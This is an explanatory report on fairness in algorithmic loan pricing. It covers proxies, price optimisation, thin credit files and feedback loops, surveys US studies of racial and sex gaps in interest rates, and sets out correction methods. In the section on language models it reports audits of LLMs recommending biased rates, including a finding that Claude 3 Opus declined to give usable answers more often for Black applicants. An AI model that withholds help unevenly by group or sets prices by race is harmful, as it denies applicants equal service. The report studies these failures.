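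Equal accuracy conflicts with the other tests too. The lender's estimates in this example are exactly right, yet among applicants who would repay, it charges the 10.65% rate to 19% of those in X and 48% of those in Y. This reflects a general result, noted in *Fair Models in Credit* (Kim, Lessmann and colleagues, 2023), that no model can meet every statistical definition of fairness when groups have different default rates. According to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, academics have mostly tried to balance error rates, whereas US regulators and courts have generally looked at gaps in favourable outcomes. A lender that picks its model by error rates alone may therefore widen the gaps that regulators measure.

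The tests can conflict even when everyone has the same risk. Suppose Group X consists of people like A and Group Y of people like B, all with a 2% probability of default. If the lender offered everyone a 9% rate, 27% of X and 38% of Y would accept. To equalise access, it would have to raise Y's rate to 10% or cut X's to 8.5%. *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints* (Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2022) proves a general version for a seller facing two groups that cost the same to serve. Even in simple settings, the seller cannot satisfy more than one of four criteria: equal prices, equal demand, equal consumer surplus (the value buyers get above what they pay) and equal average valuations among people who do not buy.

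### Proxies

Flexible models can infer which group an applicant belongs to from the data they are allowed to use. Two salaries paid into one account suggest a couple, and the age of someone's oldest credit card is a clue to their own age. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) tested this on mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, with more than 40 variables on each, by predicting each applicant's marital status, and whether they were older than the Boston-area median, from the other variables. Gillis's accuracy measure was the chance that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The predictions scored 0.84 for age and 0.90 for marital status, without the spending or device data that some online lenders hold.

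Removing proxies for race, as well as race itself, can still leave a gap in predicted risk. Gillis trained a random forest to predict default, first without race and then also without the ten variables most correlated with race. The gap in median predicted risk between white and non-white applicants narrowed but did not close. Some of the narrowing arose only because a model with fewer variables separates all applicants less. The default rates were simulated, so the exercise shows that a gap can persist but does not measure its size at any real lender.

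Kim and colleagues call this risk "triangulation", in which a combination of neutral attributes identifies someone's group although no single attribute does. Their evidence concerns access to Spanish microloans, not prices. They found that a model could look fair on each characteristic separately and still treat people with particular combinations badly, and that single parents and people with several children could lose out.

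The effect of better data depends on why the protected characteristic predicts default. Race may predict default only because it is correlated with something the lender cannot see, such as wealth. In that case, the model gains less from inferring race once it has data on wealth. Age and marital status may affect repayment directly, for example through future income, and then more data and a better model make the inference of these characteristics more accurate. More flexible models also spread predictions out, which can turn modest differences between groups into larger differences in price. In Gillis's simulation, a random forest using every variable except race separated applicants more widely than a regression using four variables.

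### Margins

Price optimisation can create a gap between groups with identical risk. Suppose that every applicant in Groups X and Y now has a 2% probability of default, but that 30% of X and 70% of Y respond to price as B does. A lender that cannot tell the two types apart charges everyone the same rate. A lender with better demand data and a better model can tell them apart, and charges 8.17% to people like A and 9.35% to people like B. The average rate is then 8.52% in Group X and 9.00% in Group Y, and the gap of nearly half a percentage point costs the average Y applicant $47 a year.

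A lender's prices can discriminate even if it never uses race or sex to set them. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, suggest that algorithms may identify borrowers who shop around little, or charge more where competition is weak. Older practices can have the same effect without a model. Gillis (2025), in *"Price Discrimination" Discrimination*, gives the example of price matching, where a lender matches rival quotes only for customers who produce them and charges everyone else more. Gillis argues that such pricing falls more heavily on racial minorities and women, often because of past disadvantage, and that lawyers and regulators have overlooked it by focusing on risk.

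Optimised margins can be higher or lower for the poorer group. Kallus and Zhou note that people on low incomes may be more sensitive to price, in which case an optimiser would offer them lower rates. In consumer credit, however, a borrower who urgently needs cash or has few other offers may accept almost any rate. The direction of the gap depends on the market, so a lender has to measure it.

### Thin files and noisy scores

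A lender that knows little about an applicant has to price the loan for the average person with a similar file. Suppose half of the people with a certain short credit history have a 2% probability of default and half have 6%. If nothing in their files separates them, the lender scores them all at 4% and sets a break-even rate of 7.71%. The break-even rate for the safer half alone would be 6.33%, so each of them overpays by $138 a year on a $10,000 loan, while the riskier half underpays by about as much. The group's average rate barely changes, but its safest members pay more than equally safe people with longer records.

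Some penalties raise the average loan price. *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit*, an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), explains that a thin credit file lowers a score by itself, because lenders prefer more information. One missed payment from years ago also counts for more when the file has little else in it.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, compared how accurately credit scores predict default for different groups of mortgage applicants in the United States. They linked the credit records of 50 million anonymised consumers to data on property deeds and mortgage lenders, and to marketing data on income and ethnicity. Lenders do not observe mortgage defaults among people they refused, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether those people defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. A widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default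 7% to 9% less accurately for minority or low-income applicants than for others. Using a separate economic model of mortgage approvals, they estimated that the random error in minority applicants' scores was about 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores.

Blattner and Nelson then tested whether the difference in accuracy between groups came from the scoring model or the data. The difference barely changed when they used separate models for each group, gave minority borrowers more weight in training, or used machine-learning models with hundreds of credit-report attributes. Differences in people's credit files, including how many loans they had held, for how long and of what kinds, explained about half of it. The rest was concentrated among people with no recorded default, where Blattner and Nelson suspect uneven reporting by lenders and real differences in how predictable default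 is.

A better algorithm therefore does little about this mechanism, but adding information missing from the file can help a good deal. Gillis points out that traditional scores rise when people pay a mortgage on time but often leave out punctual rent payments, which matter more for minority applicants. Blattner and Nelson calculated that scores that were equally precise across groups would cut the gaps in mortgage approval rates by up to half. They deliberately left prices out of their model, so that figure doesn't apply to the gap in interest rates.

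### Learning only from people who got loans

Lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they refused, which computer scientists call the selective labels problem. It becomes a fairness problem when past lenders were stricter with one group than with another.

Suppose half of the applicants with a certain credit record have a 2% probability of default and half have 8%. In one neighbourhood, loan officers used to interview these applicants closely and lend only to the safer half. Elsewhere, they lent to everyone with that record. A model trained on these loans would estimate a 2% default rate in the neighbourhood and 5% elsewhere, and set break-even rates of 6.33% and 8.42%. Once the model replaces the interviews, the neighbourhood's new borrowers also default at 5%. The stricter screening in the past has therefore made the neighbourhood's rate too low, and the lender loses an average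 of about $200 on each loan there.

If the officers had instead refused people in the neighbourhood at random, out of prejudice, the surviving records would give the right default rate on average. But there would be few records, so estimates for that neighbourhood would be noisy and its safest applicants would overpay, as people with thin files do. More records of the same kind do not remove the bias from harsh screening, and a more flexible model may fit the distorted pattern more closely. To correct the bias, the lender needs repayment information on people it would normally refuse, which it can get by approving a few of them or by following their other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did.

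### When the rate causes the default it predicted

A mistaken estimate of risk can become partly true because it changes the rate the borrower is charged. Suppose a borrower has a 2% probability of default at the break-even rate of 6.33%, and each extra percentage point on the rate adds half a percentage point to that probability, about five times the effect that DeFusco and colleagues measured in China. If the lender estimates the probability at 4% and charges 7.71%, the true probability rises from 2% to 2.7%.

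If the lender retrains its model on these loans, the mistake shrinks. The new estimate of 2.7% gives a rate of 6.80%, at which 2.2% of borrowers default, and each further round removes about two-thirds of the remaining error. Margins persist because the lender adds them again every time. A one-point margin raises default by half a point, which is included in the next model's risk estimate, so the break-even rate rises by about a third of a point and causes a few more defaults. Eventually the borrower pays about 1.5 points extra, of which one point is margin and half a point looks like a fair charge for risk. Gillis warns of this kind of cycle, in which demand-based pricing raises default and default then shuts borrowers out of cheaper credit.

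Credit files can preserve a gap between groups for much longer than a pricing model does. People who could not get a loan have no record of repaying one, so the next lender also has trouble judging their risk. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", borrowing a term for unemployment that persists after its original cause has gone. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* reports a 97-point gap in average credit scores between white and Black Americans at age 30 and a 92-point gap at age 60. If this feedback kept compounding, the gap would probably widen with age, so the figures fit better with feedback that preserves differences formed early in life.

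A lender cannot tell from more records of loans made at its own prices whether borrowers default because they are risky or because their loans are expensive. A more accurate model can make the problem worse by identifying overcharged borrowers more precisely. Randomly assigning interest rates, as Karlan and Zinman did in their South African experiment, can separate the two effects.

### Judging the inputs or the outcomes

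Gillis argues in *The Input Fallacy* that regulators should stop trying to prevent discrimination by controlling a model's inputs. Deleting protected characteristics is ineffective because other attributes reveal them, and it can widen gaps between groups. In one of the article's examples, a lender cannot observe ability and uses college attendance instead. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of each group is able and defaults at 2%, while the rest default at 8%. All the able people in the majority went to college, but colleges turned away half of the able people in the minority, and no less able people from either group attended. Minority loan applicants without a degree then default at 6% on average. A model without data on race, trained mostly on the majority, will predict a default rate close to 8% for them and charge them about 1.5 percentage points too much. A model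 with data on race would learn that lacking a degree is a weaker sign of default risk for minority applicants.

Gillis proposes testing the prices themselves. The lender would submit its finished pricing rule, and the regulator would apply it to hypothetical borrowers. The regulator could then check whether similar borrowers got similar rates, or whether the new rule widened gaps compared with the old one. The article leaves open exactly what would count as discrimination. A regulator would also have to decide which borrowers are similar, which requires a view on which attributes ought to matter, so it would still face a version of the dispute over inputs.

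Critics of outcome tests reply that these tests penalise accurate risk prediction. Suppose the lender in the first table replaces its single rate of 7.78% with exact break-even rates. Half of Group Y pays 1.45 points less, but the gap between the groups' average rates rises from zero to 1.3 points. A regulator who looked only at that gap would reject the more accurate model. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, by Bartlett and colleagues, also argues that policies focused on outputs may permit illegitimate discrimination or require corrections that US courts are unlikely to accept. It proposes an input test that splits each attribute into a part that predicts creditworthiness and a remainder, and excludes the attribute if the remainder correlates with a protected characteristic. Gillis responds that few attributes would pass, perhaps not even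 the traditional ones, and that lenders might have to stop personalising rates altogether.

The reply is persuasive against comparisons of average prices or default rates. If the lender charged exact break-even rates and everyone accepted, 3.2% of Group X and 5% of Group Y would default, although the lender would be treating nobody unfairly by the standard of risk. The reply is much weaker against the profit test that Coots and colleagues use, because accurate risk-based pricing passes that test and margins aimed at one group fail it. However, the test takes differences in risk as given, including any caused by earlier discrimination or the lender's own high rates.

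Charging the same price for the same risk can also conflict with the rule against using protected characteristics. Coots and colleagues had the full set of attributes that a US online lender used, and trained one default model without race and sex and another with estimates of both. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 0.665 and 0.667 on the measure that Gillis used. But the model without race and sex underestimated default among Black borrowers and overestimated it among women, and adding the estimates corrected both errors. At this lender, switching to "same risk, same price" would have helped women and raised rates for Black borrowers, but US law would have barred the lender from using race and sex to make the switch.

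## What have studies found when they measured the prices?

In the United States, researchers have mostly found that Black and Hispanic borrowers pay more than white borrowers of similar credit standing. The estimated gaps range from less than 0.1 percentage points on mortgages to 0.7 on car loans. In most of these studies, the researchers could not tell whether a person or a model set the rate. Coots and colleagues, however, studied a lender whose software set every rate without human involvement. They found that women paid too much for their risk and Black borrowers paid too little.

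Most of the evidence comes from mortgages because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires US lenders to report applicants' race, which they generally aren't allowed to collect for other loans. A mortgage's price has two parts, an interest rate and an upfront payment, and researchers disagree about how to combine them.

### Mortgages without default risk

A lender may know something about a borrower's risk that a researcher cannot see, so a raw gap in rates is weak evidence of discrimination. For *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett and colleagues therefore studied mortgages on which the lender bears almost no default risk. When a lender sells a mortgage to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the buyer takes on that risk and charges a fee from a published grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. Suppose two borrowers, one of them Black, take out the same loan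 on the same day, each with a credit score of 700 and a 20% deposit. The lender pays the same fee on both loans, so if it charges the Black borrower a higher rate, it cannot be charging for default risk. Similar reasoning applies to loans that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency, insures against default.

In their 2019 working paper, Bartlett and colleagues reported that Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more in interest on home purchase mortgages. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so the gap comes to about $237 in the first year of a $300,000 loan. They estimated the total cost to minority borrowers at $765 million a year, and found the gap 40% smaller at fintech lenders, which take applications online and rely heavily on algorithms.

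The version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2022 is more cautious on both counts. Its abstract puts the cost at over $450 million a year and no longer includes the draft's claim that algorithms discriminate 40% less. On loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Bartlett and colleagues found that fintech lenders' gaps were similar to those of other lenders. Fintech lenders' gaps were smaller only on FHA loans made between 2009 and 2015 and on FHA refinancings in 2018 and 2019.

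The revised study still groups loans by type of lender, and fintech lenders also differ from banks in their costs, their advertising and the customers they attract. Any of these differences could explain a smaller gap at a fintech lender. The gaps were largest in neighbourhoods with a high share of minority residents. This would fit lenders charging higher margins where they face less competition, but the rates alone cannot confirm it.

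### Upfront points

US mortgage borrowers can usually get a lower rate by paying the lender an upfront fee, measured in discount points that each cost 1% of the loan. Suppose a lender offers everyone a $300,000, 30-year mortgage at 6.75% with no points or at 6.5% with one point, which costs $3,000. Buying the point saves about $50 a month, so the borrower recovers the fee in about five years. If white borrowers tend to buy the point and Black borrowers tend not to, a researcher who looks only at rates will find a gap of up to 25 basis points, although the lender offered everyone the same terms.

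Bhutta and Hizmo (2021), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, used data on FHA loans that included the rate, the points and the fees. They found that minority borrowers paid higher rates, but that differences in points offset the gap. Lenders offered minority and white borrowers the same trade-offs between points and rates, and the two groups chose different combinations. This finding is directly relevant to Bartlett and colleagues' result, which concerns rates.

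Adjusting for points is harder than it looks, however. Suppose the lender also offers 6.35% for two points, so that the second point lowers the rate by less than the first. Half of Group X pays no points and half pays two, while everyone in Group Y pays one. Both groups pay one point on average, but X's average rate is 6.55% and Y's is 6.5%. A researcher who compared averages would report a gap of 5 basis points against Group X, more than half the size of the one in the 2019 working paper, even though the lender offers both groups the same terms. The same comparison would miss real discrimination if the lender charged Group Y 5 basis points more at every number of points, because the two averages would then match.

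Zhang and Willen (2021), in *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?*, devised a test that stays valid whatever the borrowers' preferences, so a group's greater willingness to pay points cannot produce a false gap. It compares the whole menu of rates and points that each group appears to face, using optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that finds the most efficient way to match one distribution to another. They applied the test to HMDA records from 2018 and 2019, linked to data from Optimal Blue, a platform on which lenders lock in rates. They still found price differences by race, particularly among relatively creditworthy borrowers with conforming loans, the kind that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy.

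Popick (2022), in *Did Minority Applicants Experience Worse Lending Outcomes in the Mortgage Market?*, estimated rates and discount points jointly using the expanded HMDA records for 2020, which also include credit scores. Price gaps by race remained in that analysis too.

The two accounts therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Points seem to explain the rate gap on the FHA loans that Bhutta and Hizmo studied, but they do not seem to explain all of the gap on conforming loans. For conforming loans, Zhang and Willen's test is the better evidence because it does not depend on how each group chooses between points and rates. This distinction also weakens what remains of the case for fintech lenders, because Bartlett and colleagues found smaller gaps at those lenders only on FHA loans, where a rate gap is the least reliable evidence of a price gap. Minority borrowers at fintech lenders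 might buy points more often than those at banks.

Rate differences grow much larger after the loan is made. *Mortgage Prepayment, Race, and Monetary Policy* reports that Black and Hispanic borrowers with loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac paid rates more than 50 basis points higher than white borrowers did, mainly because white borrowers more often refinanced or moved when rates fell. Most of the gap still appeared in a simulation that gave everyone the same initial rate. So even if a lender removed all discrimination from its pricing model, its Black customers would still pay more, on average, a few years later.

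### Replacing logistic regression with machine learning

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, studied the effect of replacing a lender's model while changing nothing else, which comparisons between lenders cannot show. They fitted logistic regression and machine-learning models to the same US mortgage records and compared the default probabilities each gave the same borrowers. They then used these probabilities in a simple model of a competitive credit market to estimate the rates lenders would charge.

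Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. According to FinRegLab's summary of Fuster and colleagues, approvals would probably rise in every group, but average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

A machine-learning model can lower the rate for most people in two groups and still raise the average rate in one of them. Suppose a logistic model gives 1,000 applicants, 800 from Group X and 200 from Group Y, the same 4% probability of default. On the invented one-year loan, all of them get a break-even rate of 7.71%. A machine-learning model instead gives 750 of them a 3% probability and a rate of 7.01%, and the other 250 a 7% probability and a rate of 9.89%. If 80% of X and 55% of Y get the lower rate, most people in both groups have a cheaper loan. But the average rate falls by 0.12 points in X and rises by 0.60 points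 in Y, because a larger share of Y gets the higher rate, and that rate is further above 7.71% than the lower rate is below it.

The new model in this example sorts people more finely by risk, without inferring who belongs to which group. Fuster and colleagues call this effect flexibility and distinguish it from triangulation, in which a model reconstructs race from other attributes. Researchers can tell the two apart by giving the simpler model race as an input. If machine learning's advantage came from reconstructing race, the simpler model should then catch up. Fuster and colleagues attributed the wider disparity in rates primarily to flexibility. Gillis's tests, described earlier, showed that models can recover age and marital status from mortgage data, but recovering a characteristic does not establish that it drives the prices.

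A lender that removed every proxy for race would therefore leave most of this effect in place. The result has a serious weakness because nobody paid these rates. They come from a model market in which lenders compete and set prices by predicted default, without the margins that price optimisation adds. The training data also cover only granted mortgages.

### Language models asked for a rate

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. It is not trained on a lender's repayment records, but it will give an interest rate if asked. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) used mortgages to test how these models treat information about race, since lenders already use LLMs in customer service and other work where names and addresses are available.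 They did not expect banks to price mortgages with an off-the-shelf LLM.

One study took 1,000 real mortgage applications from the 2022 HMDA records and made six versions of each, describing the applicant as Black or white and giving a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. For each of the 6,000 versions, it asked GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model at the time, whether to approve the loan and which rate to offer, from 3% to 10% in half-point steps. Because the versions were otherwise identical, any difference between the Black and white versions had to come from the stated race.

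GPT-4 Turbo recommended rates 35 basis points higher on average for Black applicants than for white applicants. Rates were set in half-point steps, so this is equivalent to moving 70% of Black applicants up one step. A white applicant would have been given the same rate with a credit score about 30 points lower. For a Black applicant with a score of 654 and a loan of $334,000, the gap was 47 basis points, or about $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years. Hispanic applicants also got higher rates, though the gap was smaller, and a 70-year-old got a rate 17 basis points above a 30-year-old's. Bowen and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women.

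Further experiments removed the stated race, or kept it and added an instruction.

| What GPT-4 Turbo was given | Black–white gap in recommended rate |
|---|---|
| Race stated, no instruction | 35 basis points |
| A typically Black or white name instead of race | 10 basis points |
| The state's city with the highest or lowest share of Black residents instead of race | 6 basis points |
| Race stated, with an instruction to "use no bias" | 14 basis points |
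| Race stated, with an instruction to comply with fair-lending law | About 25 basis points |

A real lender's system is much more likely to contain names and cities than a field for race, so 6 to 10 basis points is the more realistic estimate. Both corrective instructions narrowed the gap in rates, but neither closed it. "Use no bias" did close the gap in approval recommendations, so a lender that checked only approvals would have concluded that the instruction had worked.

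Bowen and colleagues repeated the experiment on seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the most advanced they could access in April 2024. All eight models recommended higher rates for Black applicants. Larger models were not necessarily fairer. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer to only 74% of applications describing a Black applicant, compared with nearly all of those describing a white applicant.

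Researchers also tested GPT-4 Turbo on 1,000 real mortgages, using data that included the borrowers' true credit scores and races. When they withheld the borrower's race, the model recommended rates 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers, but the gap shrank to an insignificant 5.5 basis points after they adjusted for credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. When they disclosed race, a gap of 43 basis points remained after the same adjustment. GPT-4 Turbo therefore did not seem to infer race from the financial figures alone.

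Bowen and colleagues also argue that the extra charge was unjustified because Black and white borrowers in this sample fell behind on payments about equally often, but the sample is too small to support this. In their slides for a January 2026 conference, the estimated difference in delinquency is 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.2, and the delinquency rate among other borrowers is 9.6%. The data are therefore compatible with Black borrowers falling behind anywhere from far less often to nearly twice as often as others. The experiment with identical applications does not have this problem, so it is the stronger evidence.

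*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) describes a simpler test, in which researchers told an LLM that a Black or a white man had walked into a bank for a loan and asked what interest rate he should get, at credit scores from 500 to 850. The model recommended higher rates for the Black man, mainly at scores below 600, and the gap narrowed above 650. Bowen and colleagues also found the largest gaps among applicants with low scores, who already pay the highest rates.

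It is less clear that instructions reliably reduce the gap. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested instructions on approvals rather than rates, using 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied. They showed each application to four small open models twice, once with data on the applicant's own neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority, and once with data on a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. They never stated the applicant's race. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often, by an average of 12.0 percentage points. Telling it to ignore the neighbourhood cut the gap to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Telling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act widened its gap from 4.1 points to 6.8.

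The gaps in that audit may be larger than a lender would see, because the prompts contained no credit scores and a model could therefore rely more on the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues also used one fixed message format instead of the format each model was trained on, which can change how closely a model follows instructions. Even so, the audit shows that an instruction that narrowed the gap in GPT-4 Turbo may not narrow it in another model, so a lender would have to test the wording on the model it uses.

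No published audit seems to cover rates recommended by a model released in 2025 or 2026. Bowen and colleagues' 2026 slides use GPT-4 Turbo as the main model, and Agarwal and colleagues' four models all build on releases from 2024. The 35 basis points therefore come from a superseded system, and current models could do better or worse.

### Personal loans and car loans

Unlike the mortgage researchers, Coots and colleagues studied a lender whose software made every decision. Their main sample was 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online platform made in 2019. For the profit test described earlier, they calculated the lender's annual return from each group's combined monthly repayments.

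| Group | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers | Between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Black borrowers | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

Loans to Black borrowers earned the least, so their rates were low relative to how often they defaulted. They still paid higher rates than white borrowers. The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and its average target was higher for Black borrowers than for white ones.

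Coots and colleagues checked whether something other than mispriced risk could explain the pattern. A lender that accepts lower returns on safe loans would earn less from safe groups, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups and had among the highest target returns. The researchers also tested whether men and Black borrowers might have shopped around more and accepted only good offers. Using a second sample from 125,345 applications made between 2021 and 2023, they estimated the returns if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer, and the gaps remained. This result is less certain than the main one because they had to predict returns on loans that nobody took out.

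The most likely cause was error in the risk model. The lender did not share its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the lender's data. The errors described earlier, which understated risk for Black borrowers and overstated it for women, come from that substitute. Among borrowers the lender had charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men, as expected if the lender's own model made the same errors. When the researchers added estimates of race and sex to the substitute, the average rate rose by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. The average rate for women barely changed, and they benefited mainly from a 1.5 percentage point rise in their approval rate.

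The audit covers one lender. Its loans date from 2019, so borrowers repaid them during the pandemic, when job losses and government support may have affected groups differently. The researchers had to estimate race from surnames and addresses and sex from first names. Errors in these estimates place some borrowers in the wrong group, so the true gaps may be larger than the measured ones.

Car loans show the opposite pattern. Butler, Mayer and Weston (2022), in *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market*, combined US credit bureau records with data on borrowers' characteristics. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid rates 70 basis points higher than comparable white borrowers, yet defaulted less. The effects were stronger where racial bias was more widespread and where lenders competed less. The lower default rate suggests that the higher rates were not explained by risks that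 lenders could see and the researchers could not, since those risks should have led to more defaults. In mortgage approvals, however, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* found that such hidden factors explained at least part of the remaining gap between groups.

Their data do not separate rates that a model set from rates that a dealer chose, and dealers have often had wide discretion, as at the car lender that Amaral and colleagues studied. Comparing the 70 basis points with the personal-loan audit can only suggest that automation removes the overcharge, because the two studies cover different products, borrowers and tests. An algorithm that learned margins from dealers' past prices could reproduce the overcharge.

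Coots and colleagues cite earlier work that found business credit scores underestimated the risk of late payment among minority small-business owners. This error is similar to the one in the personal-loan model, but the finding is about scores, not the rates lenders charged.

All of these gaps were measured in the United States. The Chinese and South African trials described earlier set rates at random, so they cannot show which groups a working pricing model would charge more. The American results may not apply in other countries, because protected groups, credit files and the rules on using them differ.

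### The gaps side by side

| Study | Market | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues, 2019 draft | US home-purchase mortgages, many lenders | Interest rate at equal risk | Black and Latino borrowers pay 7.9 basis points more |
| Bartlett and colleagues, 2022 version | US mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac or insured by the FHA | Yearly cost of the rate gap | Over $450 million; fintech lenders' gaps smaller only on some FHA loans |
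| Bhutta and Hizmo | US FHA mortgages | Rate, points and fees together | Differences in points offset the rate gap |
| Zhang and Willen | US mortgages, 2018–2019 | Menus of rates and points | A gap by race remains, mainly on conforming loans |
| Fuster and colleagues | US mortgages, simulated rates | Effect of switching to machine learning | Black and Hispanic borrowers less likely to gain |
| Bowen and colleagues | LLM recommendations on altered US applications | Recommended rate, identical finances | 35 basis points higher for Black applicants if race is stated, 6–10 if only a name or city hints at it |
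| Coots and colleagues | US personal loans from one online platform | Lender's annual return | 7.7% on Black borrowers against 8.3–8.8% on other groups; 9.1% on women against 8.3% on men |
| Butler and colleagues | US car loans | Interest rate at similar creditworthiness | Black and Hispanic borrowers pay 70 basis points more |

None of these researchers could see both the risk estimate and the margin behind a real lender's rate. Bartlett and colleagues isolated the margin by choosing loans on which default risk should not matter, but they could not see how the lender set it. Coots and colleagues had the lender's profit targets but not its risk score. A regulator with access to a lender's systems could obtain both and check which one produced the gap.

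None of the studies could observe how a borrower would have repaid at a different rate, so they count any defaults caused by a high rate as part of the borrower's risk. Their records also leave out people who expected a bad offer and never applied.

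## Can a lender make its prices fairer, and what does that cost?

A lender can usually narrow a price gap between groups, but the cost depends on what caused the gap. If the gap comes from the lender's margins, or from an arbitrary choice between equally accurate models, closing it may take only a few per cent of the lender's profit. If it comes from real differences in default, either the lender or other borrowers have to pay to close it. Most published cost estimates are for credit scoring. The few that cover prices come from simulations, a vaccine survey and one online lending platform.

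### Five places to make a correction

| Place | What the lender changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The weight of each past loan, or the detail in an attribute, such as treating all credit histories over ten years alike so that they reveal less about age | The model learns from an altered record |
| Default model | The training objective, or the choice among equally accurate models | Estimates of risk may become wrong for some borrowers |
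| Demand model | The same, for the bid-response function | Errors feed into margins in ways that are hard to foresee |
| Price rule | A limit on the gap between groups, or on any one rate | The rule may need to know the applicant's group |
| Final quote | Limits on staff discretion, or an adjustment to each group's rates | The causes of the gap remain |

*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) sorts fairness corrections into pre-processing, which changes the data, in-processing, which changes the training, and post-processing, which changes the output. Nearly all of them require the lender to know or estimate each past borrower's protected group, which is difficult where the law restricts collecting that information.

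### Reweighing past loans

Reweighing is a pre-processing method that changes how much each past loan counts in training, so that group and default are unrelated in the weighted data. Suppose a lender made 600 past loans to Group X, of which 30 defaulted, and 400 to Group Y, of which 40 defaulted.

1. Calculate the default rate across all loans, which is 7%.
2. Work out how many defaults each group would have at that rate, which is 42 in X and 28 in Y.
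3. Divide by the actual numbers to get the weights. A default counts 1.4 times in X and 0.7 times in Y.
4. Do the same for repaid loans, which gives weights of 0.98 in X and 1.03 in Y.
5. Train the default model on the weighted records, without group as an input.

After reweighing, a proxy for group no longer helps the model predict default, but the true default rates are still 5% for Group X and 10% for Group Y. In the extreme case, where the other attributes predicted default only by revealing the group, the model would estimate 7% for everyone. The lender would charge everyone 9.89% on the invented one-year loan, although the break-even rate is 8.42% for X and 12.22% for Y. It would gain $140 on each loan to X and lose $210 on each loan to Y. Reweighing is easier to defend when the recorded defaults overstate Group Y's risk, for example because the lender used to overcharge that group.

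### Adding a penalty to training

Lee and colleagues use an in-processing method that also works for continuous outputs such as prices. They train a model to minimise L + λψ, where L is the prediction error, ψ measures how strongly the predictions depend on protected characteristics, and λ sets the weight given to ψ.

1. Choose a value of λ.
2. Calculate the prediction error and the dependence on protected characteristics for the current model.
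3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted sum, and repeat until it stops falling.
4. Retrain with other values of λ, and record the accuracy and the remaining difference between groups each time.
5. Pick the value that gives an acceptable balance.

The model is trained for accuracy alone when λ is zero, and it gives every group nearly the same distribution of predictions when λ is very large. Lee and colleagues measure dependence with distance covariance, a statistic that is zero only when two quantities are independent. It can therefore detect differences in prices that averages miss. If everyone in one group paid 8%, while half of another group paid 6% and half paid 10%, the averages would match but the distance covariance would not be zero. The method can also cover combinations of characteristics, because a model can treat women and Black people fairly on average but still leave Black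 women worse off.

The method was tested on motor insurance claims and criminal reoffending, not on loans. In a model that predicts loan defaults, a strong penalty would remove differences that reflect real risk along with unjustified ones, so the method seems better suited to the margin in a loan price.

### Limiting the gap in rates

A lender can also keep both models unchanged and limit the prices it charges. Suppose again that two groups are the same size and equally risky, with X made up of people like applicant A and Y of people like applicant B.

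1. Find the most profitable rate for each group, which is 8.17% for X and 9.35% for Y.
2. Choose the share α of the 1.18-point gap to close.
3. Among all pairs of rates that differ by no more than (1 − α) × 1.18 points, find the pair with the highest total expected profit.
4. Check the gap on new offers, because the demand estimates may be wrong.

Closing half the gap gives rates of about 8.34% and 8.93% and reduces expected profit by 1.2%. Closing all of it gives everyone a rate of 8.57% and reduces expected profit by 4.8%. The first half costs much less than the second because profit falls only slightly when rates move a little away from the most profitable ones.

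When the lender charges both groups 8.57%, a borrower in Y saves $78 a year and one in X pays $40 more. The share of X that accepts a loan falls from 46% to 36%, while the share of Y rises from 34% to 43%. Equalising prices therefore reduces borrowing in the group that is more sensitive to price, which may be the poorer one.

Kallus and Zhou found this pattern in a Swedish survey that asked people whether they would buy a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis at a randomly chosen price. Their model predicted that 24.2% of low-income people would buy it at the most profitable single price. Personalising prices by attributes such as age and location raised that share to 27.5% and the seller's revenue by 1.7%. Setting a separate price for each income group gave 26.7%, but estimated revenue was 10% lower than with a single price. This drop is odd because the seller could always set the two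 group prices equal, so the revenue comparison needs caution.

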